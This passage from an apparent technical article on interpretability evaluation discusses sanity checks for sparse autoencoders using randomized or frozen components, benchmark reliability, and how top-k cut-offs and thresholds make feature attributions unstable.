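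*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* keeps the trained language model and makes parts of the SAE random instead. An SAE has an encoder, which decides which features are active, and a decoder, which gives each feature a direction and adds the active ones together to rebuild the original activations. The researchers built three handicapped versions:

- *Frozen decoder*: the directions are random and never change, while the encoder trains normally.
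- *Frozen encoder*: the weights that determine when each feature is active are random, and only the thresholds and the decoder train.
- *Soft-frozen decoder*: the directions start at random and can move, but their cosine similarity to the starting direction must stay at 0.8 or more. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

The soft-frozen version scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained SAE. On causal editing, it scored 0.73 and the trained SAE scored 0.72. The causal editing test swaps features to make the language model say, for example, that Paris is in Japan, without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak.

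The other two versions, with a frozen decoder or a frozen encoder, did worse. Their causal editing scores were at most 0.63, and they captured about 60% of the variance in the original activations, compared with 85% for a trained SAE and 79% for the soft-frozen version. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features had an interpretability score above 0.7. But the frozen decoder matched the trained SAE, at 0.70, on a test of how well single features identify concepts such as a text's topic.

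"Soft-frozen" features are also much less random than the name suggests. A feature that must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting direction can still turn by up to 37 degrees. If it starts at right angles to a useful direction, it can reach a similarity of 0.6 to that direction, while two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The soft-frozen version may therefore have scored well because it learned a lot.

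The small gap in interpretability is probably not measurement noise. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) repeated such tests on one SAE with different random seeds and calculated that two single interpretability scores must differ by about 0.016 to be reliably different. The trained SAE's lead of 0.03 exceeds this threshold, but the threshold covers only the randomness of the test. When Chanin compared similar SAEs across several training runs, most scores depended more on the run and when they were measured than on the SAE's design.

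These experiments show that a set of features can score high without being meaningful. They don't show that trained SAEs fail to find real features, and the researchers describe their work as a criticism of the tests, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

Their experiment on artificial activations, where the true features are known, comes closer to testing SAEs themselves. They built the activations from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time, and gave the SAEs both numbers. When some features were much more common than others, all four SAE designs captured about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, and it recovered 99.9% when all features were equally common. An SAE can therefore have the right sparsity and reconstruct the activations fairly well while missing most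 of the true features.

A test can support the claim that an explanation has found real parts of a model only if random parts would fail the test. Gao and colleagues' prediction about long lists meets this standard much better than an interpretability score does, because an untrained network has no list-closing method that could fail as lists get longer.

### Cut-offs and variance

Sparse explanations leave out features according to a rule, so a tiny change in an attribution can change which features are listed. Suppose the tenth and eleventh features have attributions of 0.31 and 0.30, and noise shifts each independently with a standard deviation of 0.01. The eleventh overtakes the tenth on 24% of the noisy copies of the input. The complete set of attributions has hardly changed, but an analyst who reads only the top ten sees a new feature.

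When the list length is fixed, swapping features with nearly equal attributions may not affect accuracy. A threshold on the attributions is riskier. Suppose five features each contribute 0.20 to a score of 1, and the explanation lists every feature with an attribution above 0.20. Slight noise puts each feature above or below the threshold with equal probability, so the list can contain any number of them from zero to five. Removing the listed features lowers the score by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.22. If the explanation always listed three features, removing them would lower the score by 0.6 every time.

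Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, studied the same effect in TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ features with the highest scores for each input. They paraphrased texts and measured how often a feature that was active on the original stayed active on the paraphrase. Common features almost always did. For rare features in GPT-2, a small language model, the result depended on $k$:

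| Features kept ($k$) | Rare features that stayed active | Inputs with a near-tie at the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64.5% | 10% |
| 64 | 59.1% | 27% |
| 128 | 49.7% | 54% |

Distance from the cut-off strongly predicted which features disappeared. Of those closest to it, 94.1% disappeared, compared with 0.6% of those farthest away. In one case, a feature ranked 128th fell to 155th after a paraphrase that kept the sentence's meaning. Some disappearances may be correct, since a rare feature can represent a particular word that the paraphrase replaced.

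The sparsest setting was also the most stable, so these results don't support a general rule that sparser explanations vary more. Stability depends on how closely the scores are packed around the cut-off, and with $k = 128$ the cut-off fell among many nearly equal scores. That setting also reconstructed the activations most accurately, so choosing $k$ by reconstruction alone would have favoured the least stable features.

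Huang and colleagues reduced the problem by training the SAE so that a text's active features still rank above their closest competitors when the text is paraphrased. On new texts, the share of rare features that stayed active rose from 46.7% to 55.5%. This training helped only slightly on a second language model and not at all on a third, where near-ties were less common. They did not test whether the features that now stay active describe the language model more accurately.

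For feature attribution, an evaluator can test whether a cut-off matters by applying both a fixed list length and a threshold to the same noisy copies and comparing the variance of the score drop. The evaluator can also report the gap between the last feature on the list and the first one left out, so that an analyst can examine both features if they are nearly tied.
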